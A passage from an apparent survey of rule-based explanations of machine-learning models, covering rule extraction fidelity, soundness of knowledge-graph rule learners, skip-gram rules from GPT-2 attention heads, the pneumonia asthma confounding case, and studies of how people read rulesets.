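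The drawback is the length of the ruleset. The networks in the experiments had only nine hidden neurons, six in one layer and three in the next, and Lal and Mithal divided each numerical column into three ranges. They also tried a shorter version that keeps only the rules covering at least one training case.

| Dataset | All rules | Shorter version | Fidelity, shorter version | Fidelity of shorter version where the network was wrong |
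|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For the census data, even a list of every distinct positive case in the training data would be much shorter than the NN2Rules list, at 1,793 entries. Part of the length comes from NN2Rules always testing the columns in the same order, which can split one short rule into many longer ones. A better method might find a shorter exact list. Dropping the rules that cover no training case makes the census list much shorter. It removes few rules from the nursery and cars lists, but those lists then match only about half of the network's errors.

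The full list always gives the same prediction as the network but reaches it differently, by looking up combinations of values where the network adds up numbers. Rudin's point that a perfect explanation makes the black box unnecessary holds here in principle, but few people would want to read 12,802 rules.

### Why Neural-LP's rules can misstate its predictions

Some networks are designed to learn rules. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced Neural-LP, which predicts missing links in knowledge graphs, and described a way to display a trained model as logical rules. In *DRUM* (2019), Sadeghian and colleagues presented a successor with higher-quality rules. They measured quality by having people go through the rules and pick out the first one that seemed wrong. This tests whether the rules are plausible, but a model can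 make its predictions in some other way even if every rule is true.

Like Dash and Gonçalves's method, both models use weighted path rules, such as the one about granddaughters. They score a possible link between x and y as follows:

score(x, y) = Σ w_r · n_r(x, y)

Here w_r is the weight of rule r, and n_r(x, y) is the number of paths from x to y that satisfy it. The model predicts the link if the score exceeds a threshold. The model is a weighted ruleset, except that a rule counts once for every path that satisfies it.

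*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model's rule doesn't match its predictions. The model has a single rule, with a weight of 1: if X had contact with Y, and Y has a disease, then X has it too. The threshold for predicting a disease is 1.5. If Alice had contact with one flu patient, her score is 1 and the model doesn't predict flu, even though the rule implies she has it. If she had contact with two, her score is 2 and the model predicts flu.

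The standard way to extract rules is to list those whose weight exceeds a cutoff, without their weights. With a cutoff of 1.5, the list for this model is empty, so it doesn't explain why Alice has flu. With a cutoff of 0.5, the list includes the contact rule, which without its weight implies that everyone who had contact with even one flu patient has flu.

*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) analyses this problem for Neural-LP. It calls a set of rules sound if the model predicts everything the rules derive, and complete if the rules derive everything the model predicts. Both must hold for every possible knowledge graph, a much stricter requirement than high fidelity on test data. Setting the cutoff at or above the model's threshold makes the rules sound, but for some models, no set of ordinary if-then rules is both sound and complete.

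The proof uses the fact that ordinary rules can't count how many different people meet a condition. Suppose Alice had contact with Bob and Carol, who both have flu, so the model diagnoses her. A complete set of rules must also derive this diagnosis. If Bob then replaces Carol everywhere in the graph, every condition that held for Carol holds for Bob, so the rules still derive the diagnosis. But Alice now has only one contact with flu, and the model no longer diagnoses her. The rules are therefore not sound.

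The gap was also large in practice. Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted sound rules from trained models and counted how many of the models' predictions the rules covered. On most versions of FB15k-237 and NELL-995, two knowledge graphs of general facts, the rules often covered less than 3%. On versions of WN18RR, they typically covered 5–30%. A rule's weight is a product of several numbers, up to seven in this experiment, and most are below 0.5. Few rules therefore exceed the threshold alone, although the summed weights of many rules can. Wang and colleagues did the same for DRUM, and the rules covered less than 7% of predictions on every graph.

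Printing every rule with its weight and counting the paths would avoid this error, but the list would be very long. In one version of FB15k-237, which has 180 relations, DRUM chooses among about 130,000 possible rules for each relation, even with a limit of two steps. Newer rule learners have similar problems. In *GLIDR* (2025), no extraction method worked best for all rules, and one extracted rule for nieces combined a rule about uncles with a rule about aunts.

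### Making the extracted rules exact

Wang and colleagues proved that ordinary rules can't describe every DRUM model either, and extended the rules so that they can. The new rules can include the condition that two people are different, which makes counting possible. In the flu example, the exact rule is that X has the disease if X had contact with two different people, Y1 and Y2, who both have it.

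For each rule, the extraction method only needs to count paths until their combined weight passes the threshold on its own, so the count is finite. If the threshold is 1.5, this takes two paths with a weight of 1, or 151 with a weight of 0.01. But the method has to consider every combination of these counts across all the rules, which takes far too long for a realistic model.

Wang and colleagues therefore offer two compromises. The first is to extract only the rules needed for the predictions on one particular graph, which took less than three minutes for each benchmark. These rules are sound and cover all of those predictions, but they can be long and hard to read, and they may miss predictions if the graph changes.

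The second compromise is to change the model so that it can't count. A version called SMDRUM takes the best path within each of its three parts and adds up the results. MMDRUM uses only the single best path overall, so the standard list of rules describes its predictions exactly. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the versions of each graph:

| Knowledge graph | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
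|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 (4 versions) | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| NELL-995 (4 versions) | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
| WN18RR (4 versions) | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| Family relations | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

Using exact rules lowered scores little or not at all on FB15k-237 and the family graph, but by ten points on WN18RR. Almost all of the loss on NELL-995 came from one version, where the score fell from 85.4 to 31.9. MMDRUM can't combine evidence from two paths, so it can't learn that someone who was born in a country and also lives there is probably a citizen. Tena Cucala and colleagues changed Neural-LP in a similar way and found that it performed about as well as before.

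### Graph networks without a single sound rule

In Neural-LP and DRUM, an additional fact can only raise a score, but in most graph neural networks it can also lower one because some weights are negative. Ordinary rules cannot represent this lowering, because once a rule's conditions hold, no further fact can undo its conclusion.

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) studies a popular type of graph network for knowledge graphs. If adding enough suitable facts to the graph can always push an output below the threshold, no rule for that output is sound. The researchers checked for this property and found it in every output of the networks they trained in the normal way.

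This was true even when the data followed simple rules. In one experiment, Morris and colleagues generated most of the correct answers from rules of the form "if X and Y have one relation, they also have another". The network reached 99.66% accuracy, but none of these rules was sound for it. A second network, in which they set all negative weights to zero during training, had nearly the same accuracy (99.67%), but 98% of the rules were sound for it.

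However, soundness is a very strict standard. To show that a rule is unsound, Morris and colleagues may have to attach many artificial neighbours to an entity, and real graphs might never look like that. The result rules out a description without exceptions, but a planted rule could still predict the network's output correctly on almost all realistic graphs.

Removing negative weights also has a drawback if the data contain real exceptions. Morris and colleagues created another dataset from both simple rules and rules with an "unless" condition. They also tried intermediate networks, in which they set small weights to zero until, for more than a certain share of outputs, adding facts could no longer lower the value.

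| Training method | Accuracy | Planted simple rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% of outputs can't fall | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% can't fall | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% can't fall | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

### Rules from the weights of a language model

*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Attention heads collect information from earlier tokens. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) represent each head's inputs and outputs as lists of features, and the rules are meant to state which input features activate an output feature.

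For one output feature at the current token, the head's calculation is approximately:

activation = max(0, Σ_i a_i · Σ_k f_k(i) · value(k))

Here a_i is the attention to token i, and f_k(i) is how active input feature k is at that token. The number value(k) states how much feature k raises or lowers the output feature. The attention itself also depends on features:

a_i is proportional to exp(Σ_q Σ_k f_q(now) · f_k(i) · attn(q, k))

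attn(q, k) measures how strongly feature q at the current token draws attention to tokens with feature k. Both value(k) and attn(q, k) come from the weights of GPT-2 and the SAEs, not from a sample of texts. The formulas leave out the part of the embedding that the SAE does not reconstruct.

If attn(q, k) and value(k) are both high, the head follows a skip-gram rule in which the output feature becomes active when feature k occurred earlier and feature q occurs now. One first-layer rule responds to "then" after an earlier "If".

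An absence rule describes an input feature that prevents an output feature from becoming active. For example, one output feature becomes active at "com" after "://", as in a web address. If the text also contains "twitter", that word draws attention away from "://" and the activation falls. Someone who looked only at texts with high activation would see many web addresses and might never notice that Twitter's were missing.

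Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active the more often the word "games" has appeared.

Friedman and colleagues use the weights to select 10,000 candidates for each output feature from about 600 million possible pairs of input features. They then rank the candidates, either by weight or by their measured effect on a small sample of texts. To test the skip-gram rules, they predict that the output feature is active if any of the top-ranked pairs occurs. This replaces the head's weighted sum with a simple "or", much as the standard extraction from Neural-LP drops the weights. Although the rules come from the weights, they only approximate what the head does.

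The test was also easy. For each feature, it compared the texts that activated it most strongly with an equal number of random texts that did not activate it. It included few weak activations or near misses, so it was bad at detecting rules that apply too often. Suppose that a set of rules flags 90% of the texts that activate a feature and 10% of the others. In a balanced test, 90% of the flagged texts activate the feature. If the feature is active in only 1% of ordinary texts, only about 8% of the flagged texts do. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours rules that apply widely.

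On this test, about 100 skip-gram rules described most features well. The results got worse in later layers, even with more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the SAE features may be poor building blocks there. Later layers also work with features that earlier layers have combined, so rules about those features no longer translate directly into words. The method also doesn't describe GPT-2's other layers, which sit between the attention layers and transform each token separately.

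Absence rules are a more basic problem for a list of skip-grams because, as in the relational graph networks, an additional fact can cancel a conclusion. Friedman and colleagues looked for distractors, features like "twitter" that attract attention and suppress the output. They found one for most output features, and more often in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor.

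An experiment on the first layer tested this by adding up to four copies of the distracting word to the beginning of texts that activated a feature. The activation fell further with each copy. This is stronger evidence than fidelity because it shows that changing what the rule mentions changes the network's calculation in the way the rule predicts.

A description of the whole model would still be extremely long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues used 2,048 output features for each. At 100 rules per feature, describing the heads alone would take about 29 million skip-gram rules.

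## Whether learned rules reflect real causes

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. They found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), this pattern came to light because one of the study's methods, a rule learner, produced it as a rule. Asthma patients died less often because they received intensive care, so a doctor who followed the rule and sent them home would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

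The rule confuses two probabilities:

P(death | asthma) and P(death | asthma, do(treat at home))

Hospital records show the share of pneumonia patients with asthma who die under the care they usually get. Deciding whether to send these patients home requires knowing the share who would die if all of them were sent home, whatever doctors would normally choose. Suppose 5% of them die in intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die in hospital. The records contain the 5% and the 11% but not the 20%, so asthma looks protective.

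### The pneumonia study

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner, which produced a kind of weighted ruleset. One program generated a large set of candidate rules, such as "systolic blood pressure below 60: high risk", and another selected some of them. If the rules that applied to a patient disagreed, the system added up the strengths of the rules on each side.

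The doctors in the project wanted at most about 1% of the patients rated low-risk to die. One ruleset met this standard on 4,352 new patients. It rated 1,521 of them low-risk, and 15 of those died. But every patient in the data had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model learned from these data depends on the assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would do just as well at home. This assumption is false for asthma patients, and testing on more hospital patients can't reveal the problem.

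*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared the rule learner with seven other methods. Neither paper prints the asthma rule, but Caruana, a co-author of the comparison, later described how it affected the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Nobody could see whether the networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but the researchers were certain they had.

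The researchers knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without the asthma column, but they rejected the networks because they didn't know what else might need fixing. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but was easy to correct.

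In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a newer readable model, a GAM that can include pairs of columns. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly above boosted trees (0.849) and logistic regression (0.843). It again associated asthma with a lower risk of death, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier or more intensive care. Risk was also lower for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, probably because doctors often skip the test for patients who look healthy. Such patterns help predict deaths, but they partly reflect how doctors treat and test patients.

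Whether that is a fault depends on how the model is used. According to Caruana's slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), the unedited model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, while a doctor choosing a treatment has to know what would happen if the care changed.

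### Equally accurate rulesets with different conditions

The asthma pattern was clearly present in the data, but often the data don't favour one set of conditions over another. Cooper and colleagues used each of their eight models to select a given share of the patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those patients died. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, although the models used between 6 and 46 columns. Showing a statistically significant difference from logistic regression would have taken between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the comparison.

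The six-column model didn't include age. It couldn't identify small groups of patients at especially low risk, but otherwise it did about as well as the other seven models, which all used age. Someone who read only the six-column model might conclude that age hardly matters in pneumonia.

Suppose almost all of a clinic's patients who book more than 30 days ahead are new patients, and few others are. A rule that adds two points for booking early and a rule that adds two points for being new would predict missed appointments equally well. Offering earlier dates can reduce missed appointments if the long wait makes people forget, but not if new patients are simply less committed to the clinic.

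Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis developed a way to list all the nearly optimal rulesets that can be built from given candidate rules (*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, 2024). Their rulesets have no points and predict "yes" if any rule applies, so adding a rule can never remove a false alarm. If the first few rules already cause too many false alarms, the search can skip every longer ruleset that begins with them. When the full list would be too long, the method draws a nearly uniform random sample from it. Ciaperoni and colleagues explored sets of up to 100 million rulesets.

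Ciaperoni and colleagues plotted rulesets for the COMPAS data about rearrest. These had accuracies between 56% and 65% and differed widely in how equally they treated people of different races and genders. Nine percentage points is a wide range, so some of these differences may be due to differences in accuracy. But they also print two rulesets with similar accuracy, and the gap between races in the rate of positive predictions is much larger for one than for the other.

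*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* lists ways to measure disagreement among good models. Ambiguity is the number of people whose prediction would change under at least one other good model. Discrepancy is the largest number of predictions that would change if one other good model replaced the current one. Model class reliance is the range of a column's importance across all the good models. If the low end is near zero, accurate prediction doesn't require that column. *VAR* (2025) cites several studies that recommend such ranges because a column's importance in a single model can be misleading.

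These ideas are harder to apply to weighted rulesets. *Falling Trees* (2026) notes that existing methods for listing good rule lists and rulesets don't consider predicted probabilities, which are a main output of a weighted ruleset. Analysts can still learn rules from several samples of the data and compare the results.

### Rules that reappear in new samples

SIRUS, a rule learner by Clément Bénard and colleagues, grows a random forest of shallow trees, each on a different random sample, and treats the path to each node as a rule. The trees may split a column only at a few fixed thresholds, so exactly the same rule can occur in many trees. SIRUS keeps the rules that occur most often. A rule that appears in a large share of the trees probably doesn't depend on a few unusual patients, and a new sample from the same population is likely to produce it again.

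Without the fixed thresholds, the trees might split age at 59.5, 60.5 and 61, and the method would count three rare rules instead of one common one. Fixing the thresholds may reduce accuracy if the best threshold lies between the permitted ones. FLARE's thresholds can move during training, and its developers acknowledge that they haven't measured how much its rules change from one random start to another.

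Stability is evidence that a pattern isn't an accident of the sample, but it doesn't make the pattern causal. The asthma pattern was very stable. A rule learner, logistic regression and a GAM all found it, and a larger sample of hospital patients would have made it more certain. Rules can even stay accurate on unfamiliar patients, as those in *NeuroRule* did, without being causal. The asthma rule would predict deaths correctly in any hospital that sends asthma patients to intensive care.

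### Random rules with learned points

Accuracy is also weak evidence that a ruleset's conditions are the right ones. The developers of FLARE tested this in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* with four published methods that learn rules or trees by gradient descent. They ran each method on 42 tables, kept its rules, and set new points with a logistic regression. They then replaced the learned rules with the same amount of random ones and set the points in the same way. The scores are macro-F1:

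| Method | As published | Learned rules, new points | Random rules, new points | Tables where learned rules did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.0 | 71.3 | 66.3 | 37 of 42 |
| RL-Net | 63.5 | 66.6 | 52.5 | 41 of 42 |
| DR-Net | 57.9 | 59.5 | 51.2 | 32 of 42 |
| GradTree | 60.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 39 of 42 |

Learned rules beat random rules by 5 to 14 points when the rulesets were the same size. But the larger ruleset from 30 random trees scored 72.2, beating every other score in the table and the 70.0 that RRL, the best of the published methods, reached after tuning.

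Random rules can approximate a real pattern because their points can make up for badly placed conditions. Suppose the risk of missing an appointment falls sharply at age 60. A random ruleset may have no rule with that threshold, but it may have "over 57" and "over 63". If each subtracts one point, the score falls by one point after 57 and another after 63, which is nearly right for most patients. With hundreds of random thresholds, a regression can approximate the true pattern closely. The "over 57" rule therefore improves the prediction even though nothing happens at 57 to change the risk.

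FLARE's search for conditions improved scores moderately. A single model with 100 one-condition rules scored 73.6 with learned conditions and 71.3 with random ones. In an average of eight larger models, the scores were 76.8 and 75.0, respectively. A model that included every one-condition rule scored 74.2, higher than the model that searched for 100 of them.

The search mattered much more on the citation dataset Cora, where conditions refer to thousands of different words. Random rules reached 45% or 52% accuracy, depending on how the rules described neighbouring papers, and learned rules reached 71% or 73%. A random combination of rare words applies to almost no papers, so no choice of points can make it useful.

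The experiment therefore implies that a long ruleset can predict well even if most of its conditions are arbitrary, not that conditions are irrelevant. If a ruleset with only five rules predicts equally well, its conditions are more likely to mark real differences between cases, because there are far fewer point values to fit to the data. Real differences can still be misleading, as the one between patients with and without asthma was.

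### Recovering known rules

Artificial data with known rules make it possible to check directly whether an algorithm finds the right conditions. In FLARE's four artificial tasks, where learned and random conditions both led to perfect predictions, a combination of conditions on ten concepts defined each class. The share of these combinations that appeared as a rule also depended on the size of the model:

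| Version of FLARE | Learned conditions | Random conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 90% | 42% |
| Single model | 46% | 8% |

The single model with learned conditions made no errors although it contained fewer than half of the true combinations. A weighted ruleset can do this because adding the weights of separate rules can have the same effect as joining their conditions with "and". Suppose an image belongs to a class if it shows something red and striped. The rules "red: +1" and "striped: +1" with a constant of −1.5 give a score of 0.5 if both conditions hold and a negative score otherwise. They make the same predictions as the single rule "red AND striped", even though the ruleset doesn't contain that rule.

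The larger model had an easier task because it contained more rules. With ten yes-or-no concepts, there are only 180 possible rules with two conditions, so a model with many random rules will contain some of the right ones by chance. The high recovery rate for learned conditions is encouraging, but it comes from tasks in which the algorithm could choose from all the relevant concepts. The pneumonia data had no column for intensive care, so no ruleset learned from it could have shown that the treatment, not asthma, lowered the risk.

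### Rules about the effects of a treatment

Some methods do look for causes, such as the PC algorithm, one of the eight methods that Cooper and colleagues applied to the pneumonia data. It tests which columns remain related when other columns are held constant, then uses the results to work out which diagrams of cause and effect fit the data. Often more than one diagram fits, and Cooper and colleagues point out that such diagrams are equivalent for predicting deaths but not for predicting the effects of different treatments.

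Some of the PC algorithm's results also suggested that the data lacked an important variable, so the researchers could not use the diagrams directly. They used the algorithm only to select columns for a logistic regression. The resulting model had nine columns and was one of the simplest in the study, but it was an ordinary predictor.

Causal rule methods have a narrower aim. They look for groups of people for whom a treatment works especially well or badly, and describe each group with a rule. If doctors assign the treatment at random, the effect in the group that rule r covers is:

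effect(r) = average outcome of treated people in r − average outcome of untreated people in r

Suppose the clinic calls a random half of its patients the day before their appointment:

| Group | Missed without a call | Missed with a call | Effect of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed one of the last three appointments | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| Missed none of them AND booked more than 30 days ahead | 20% | 8% | −12 points |
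| Everyone else | 6% | 5% | −1 point |

A ruleset that predicts missed appointments would give the most points for having missed one before. A clinic needs this ruleset to decide how many appointments to overbook. To decide whom to call, it needs a causal ruleset, which would single out the patients for whom a call is most likely to prevent a missed appointment.

A search through thousands of possible groups will find some in which the treatment seems to work well just by chance. A common safeguard is to find the rules on one part of the data and estimate the effects on another. Treatment that wasn't assigned at random is a more serious problem, because researchers then have to assume they have recorded everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They also need treated and untreated people in every group.

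The pneumonia data fail the second requirement because none of the patients stayed at home, so no causal rule method could have used these data to estimate what would happen to asthma patients at home. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random, since some seriously ill patients would have been sent home. They suggested assigning doctors at random instead, giving half of them access to the model's predictions. If those doctors' patients stayed at home more often and did at least as well, this would be evidence that the model is useful, even if some of its rules aren't causal.

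### The direction of a heart disease rule

Readable rules can also reveal mistakes in the data. A likely example is the surprising heart disease rule that Lotfian Delouee and colleagues translated from an embedding:

IF maximum heart rate is above 149 AND ST depression is at most 1.4, THEN heart disease is present.

AIM-AHEAD's *Heart Disease*, a catalogue page for the dataset, defines the first column as the highest heart rate the patient achieved and the second as how far exercise lowers the ST segment, a part of the electrocardiogram. People with healthy hearts can usually reach a higher rate during exercise, and a large ST depression can mean that the heart muscle isn't getting enough blood. The rule therefore describes patients who are less likely than average to have heart disease.

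If the labels were correct, such a rule should do worse than chance at identifying people with the disease, but its balanced accuracy on the test patients was 0.73. The class called "disease present" most likely consists of the patients without heart disease.

A copy of this dataset with reversed labels is in circulation. In the original coding, described on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* page, 0 means no heart disease and 1 to 4 mean that it is present. Burleigh (2020) noticed that many columns in a copy from the data science website Kaggle were related to the disease in the opposite direction from what one would expect, and learned from other users that the labels were reversed. The first patient in that copy, a 63-year-old with a maximum heart rate of 150 and an ST depression of 2.3, is labeled 1 there but 0 in JNTUH's *Heart Disease uci*, a student assignment that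 uses a file with the original coding.

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues cite the original dataset but don't explain how they coded the labels. They may have used a copy with reversed labels or swapped the class names. They discuss the rule's accuracy and note that doctors already use both measurements to assess cardiac risk, but they don't comment on the rule's direction.

An accuracy test can't detect this error, because the training and test labels are reversed together. The original embedding rule was even more accurate than the translated one, with a score of 0.99, but it only requires number 12 in the embedding to be at most 0.15 and number 1 to be above 0.33, which gives a cardiologist nothing to object to. A cardiologist would probably see the problem in the translated rule within seconds.

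Correcting the labels still wouldn't make the rule causal. A low maximum heart rate during exercise can result from heart disease, and a drug that raised the heart rate would not open a blocked artery.

### Correcting the errors that readers see

Defenders of readable models can reply that the asthma rule is a success story, because the researchers saw the error and could correct it. Caruana and colleagues made their 2015 model especially easy to edit by shifting each curve so that it averages zero over all patients. Removing a curve therefore doesn't change the average score. In an ordinary weighted ruleset, deleting a rule can change the average, so the constant should be adjusted to compensate. For example, if a rule subtracts 0.5 points and covers 10% of patients, deleting it raises the average score by 0.05, so the constant should fall by 0.05.

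Deleting the asthma rule would only stop the model from treating asthma as protective. Reflecting the real danger would require adding points for asthma, and no one can tell from the hospital data how many. Retraining the model without the asthma column could also let some of the false pattern return through related columns, such as wheezing, whose points may change to make up for the missing one. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing columns can change the remaining curves in this way.

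Readers also can't correct a pattern that the readable model doesn't contain. In an AAAS abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana suggests that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers didn't know this at the time because their rule learner had found no such rules. They saw the patterns only when they trained the newer GAM. A readable model can therefore reveal some problems in a dataset, but a black box trained on the same data may have learned others.

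The asthma and heart disease rules were easy to question because they contradict medical knowledge. A false rule that agrees with what people expect is much harder to notice. The 2015 model has a small jump in risk at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest a possible reason is that many people retire at around 65, which may change their activity and health insurance. They add that such jumps could also come from overfitting or from other variables, including unmeasured ones. A reader convinced by the retirement explanation might not consider these alternatives.

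Errors can also exaggerate a real effect. In the 2015 model, cancer increased the predicted risk of death, as doctors would expect. If doctors had treated pneumonia less aggressively in patients with advanced cancer, their decisions would account for part of that increase, but nobody would have reason to investigate because the effect was in the expected direction. Rules from language models may be especially prone to this problem. CLIPPER's errors increased when Kumar and colleagues hid the column names, which suggests that the language model relies partly on its existing associations with those names. These associations may make it less likely to propose rules that sound absurd, but more likely to propose false rules that sound right.

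## Whether people can read and check learned rules

Researchers who call a ruleset readable usually support the claim by counting its rules and conditions, but this count doesn't measure what people can do with the ruleset. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes three qualities. A model is comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases, justifiable if it agrees with what they already know, and plausible if they accept it as an explanation. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is short and easy to apply, but it contradicts what people know about the weather.

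### Short rules and convincing rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested how plausible people find learned rules by showing them pairs of rules with similar coverage, one short and one long. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, while the long rule had four conditions, about the gills, stalk, ring and spores. They chose topics that participants would understand but couldn't judge as experts. In total, 258 people gave 1,002 judgments.

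The table shows the correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number means that people preferred longer rules.

| Topic | Rule pairs | Correlation | Correlation after a test on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | – |
| Movie ratings | 32 | −0.01 | – |

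People didn't prefer the shorter rules on any topic. One reason may be that they misread "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most guests are one or the other, so a reader may think an extra condition makes a rule broader. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with people who had passed test questions on this point. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms.

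Readers also paid little attention to how many cases a rule covered. One rule predicted that English-language films are bad and was right about 518 of 995 (52%). Another made the same prediction only for those released in 2010 and was right about 29 of 55 (53%). The second rule's small advantage could easily be luck. When Fürnkranz and colleagues printed such figures next to the rules, people favoured rules with a higher percentage, but the number of films covered made no difference to their preference. A reader who checks rules this way will tend to approve narrow rules that fit chance patterns in the data.

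Earlier studies found different effects of model size, perhaps because they tested different things. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered more slowly and less accurately with larger models. In another study, by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew something about the topic, and smaller ones easier when the topic was unfamiliar.

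### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how long people took to use rulesets of different kinds. The rules were about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong. The table shows how much time each addition cost people who answered correctly:

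| Addition to the ruleset | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's "then" part | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

The result in the last row could be due to chance. A new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster with rules that spelled out a concept each time than with rules that defined it once and then used its name.

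Any measure that counts all conditions equally probably understates how hard it is to read rules built on clusters or SAE features. "Age over 60" and "a piece from cluster 2 occurs in region 1" are one condition each, but the second requires the reader to learn what cluster 2 is.

In a study by Lage and colleagues, larger rulesets slowed people down but did not clearly make them less accurate, perhaps because the researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about how changing a fact would affect a recommendation than to work out the recommendation itself, and they made more mistakes. A rejected loan applicant is likely to ask this kind of question.

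The results come from people who were already fairly good at the task. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 participants but kept only about 370, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Some of the people excluded were probably rushing to get paid. Participants also didn't have to add up points, as they would with a weighted ruleset.

### Following rules and understanding them

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared a decision tree with a weighted sum as explanations of a small neural network that classified wines or mushrooms. The 340 participants tried to predict the network's output. Another 300 people failed a simple comprehension test and didn't take part. Participants could see the tree or the weights in some rounds but had to rely on memory in others. Each explanation agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so a person who followed it perfectly would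 have scored 90%.

People who could see the tree judged 78.7% of mushrooms and 74.8% of wines correctly. Those working from memory got 63.9% right on each. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. Neither format was better overall. People did better with the tree on mushrooms when the explanation was in view (78.7% against 65.6%), but better with the weights on wine from memory (72.3% against 63.9%).

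People did worse when they had to change one property of a wine so that the network would classify it differently, succeeding 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. Using six weights instead of three, or making the tree one level deeper, had no significant effect, but even the larger versions were small. No group used a weighted ruleset, which combines a tree's thresholds with a weighted sum.

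People can predict a model's output without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted an AI's decisions about time series and then described its rule in their own words. Among those who saw fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 80% of the predictions right. Of these, only 12 described the rule correctly, while nine described a wrong rule and two saw no pattern. Some may have understood more than they could put into words, since the data were abstract and unfamiliar, but people who can't state a rule will have trouble objecting to it.

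### What points add to the reader's task

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people read separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than ordered rule lists. Weighted rulesets are also unordered, but their points create other difficulties.

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) require a complete reason for a prediction to guarantee that prediction whatever the other facts about the case are. People can find such reasons by hand if rules with opposite predictions never apply to the same case. Siala and colleagues found that widely used rule learners produce rulesets where such rules do apply to the same case, and where some conditions are redundant.

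Weighted rulesets are designed to allow rules that conflict. The clinic's ruleset started from −2 points, added 3 for patients who had recently missed an appointment and booked far ahead, and subtracted 2 for a confirmation by phone. If only the first rule applies to a patient, the score is 1 and the model predicts a missed appointment. The complete reason for that prediction includes both the rule and the lack of a phone confirmation, since a confirmation would have lowered the score to −1. With 30 rules, the complete reason might include a dozen facts about what didn't happen.

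Points are also hard to check one rule at a time, because they depend on which other rules are in the set. Suppose the clinic has these past bookings:

| Patients | Bookings | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or over, booked by phone | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| 30 or over, booked online | 190 | 10 (5%) |
| Under 30, booked by phone | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Under 30, booked online | 600 | 200 (33%) |

A logistic regression gives the following points, depending on whether the ruleset contains both rules or only the one about online booking:

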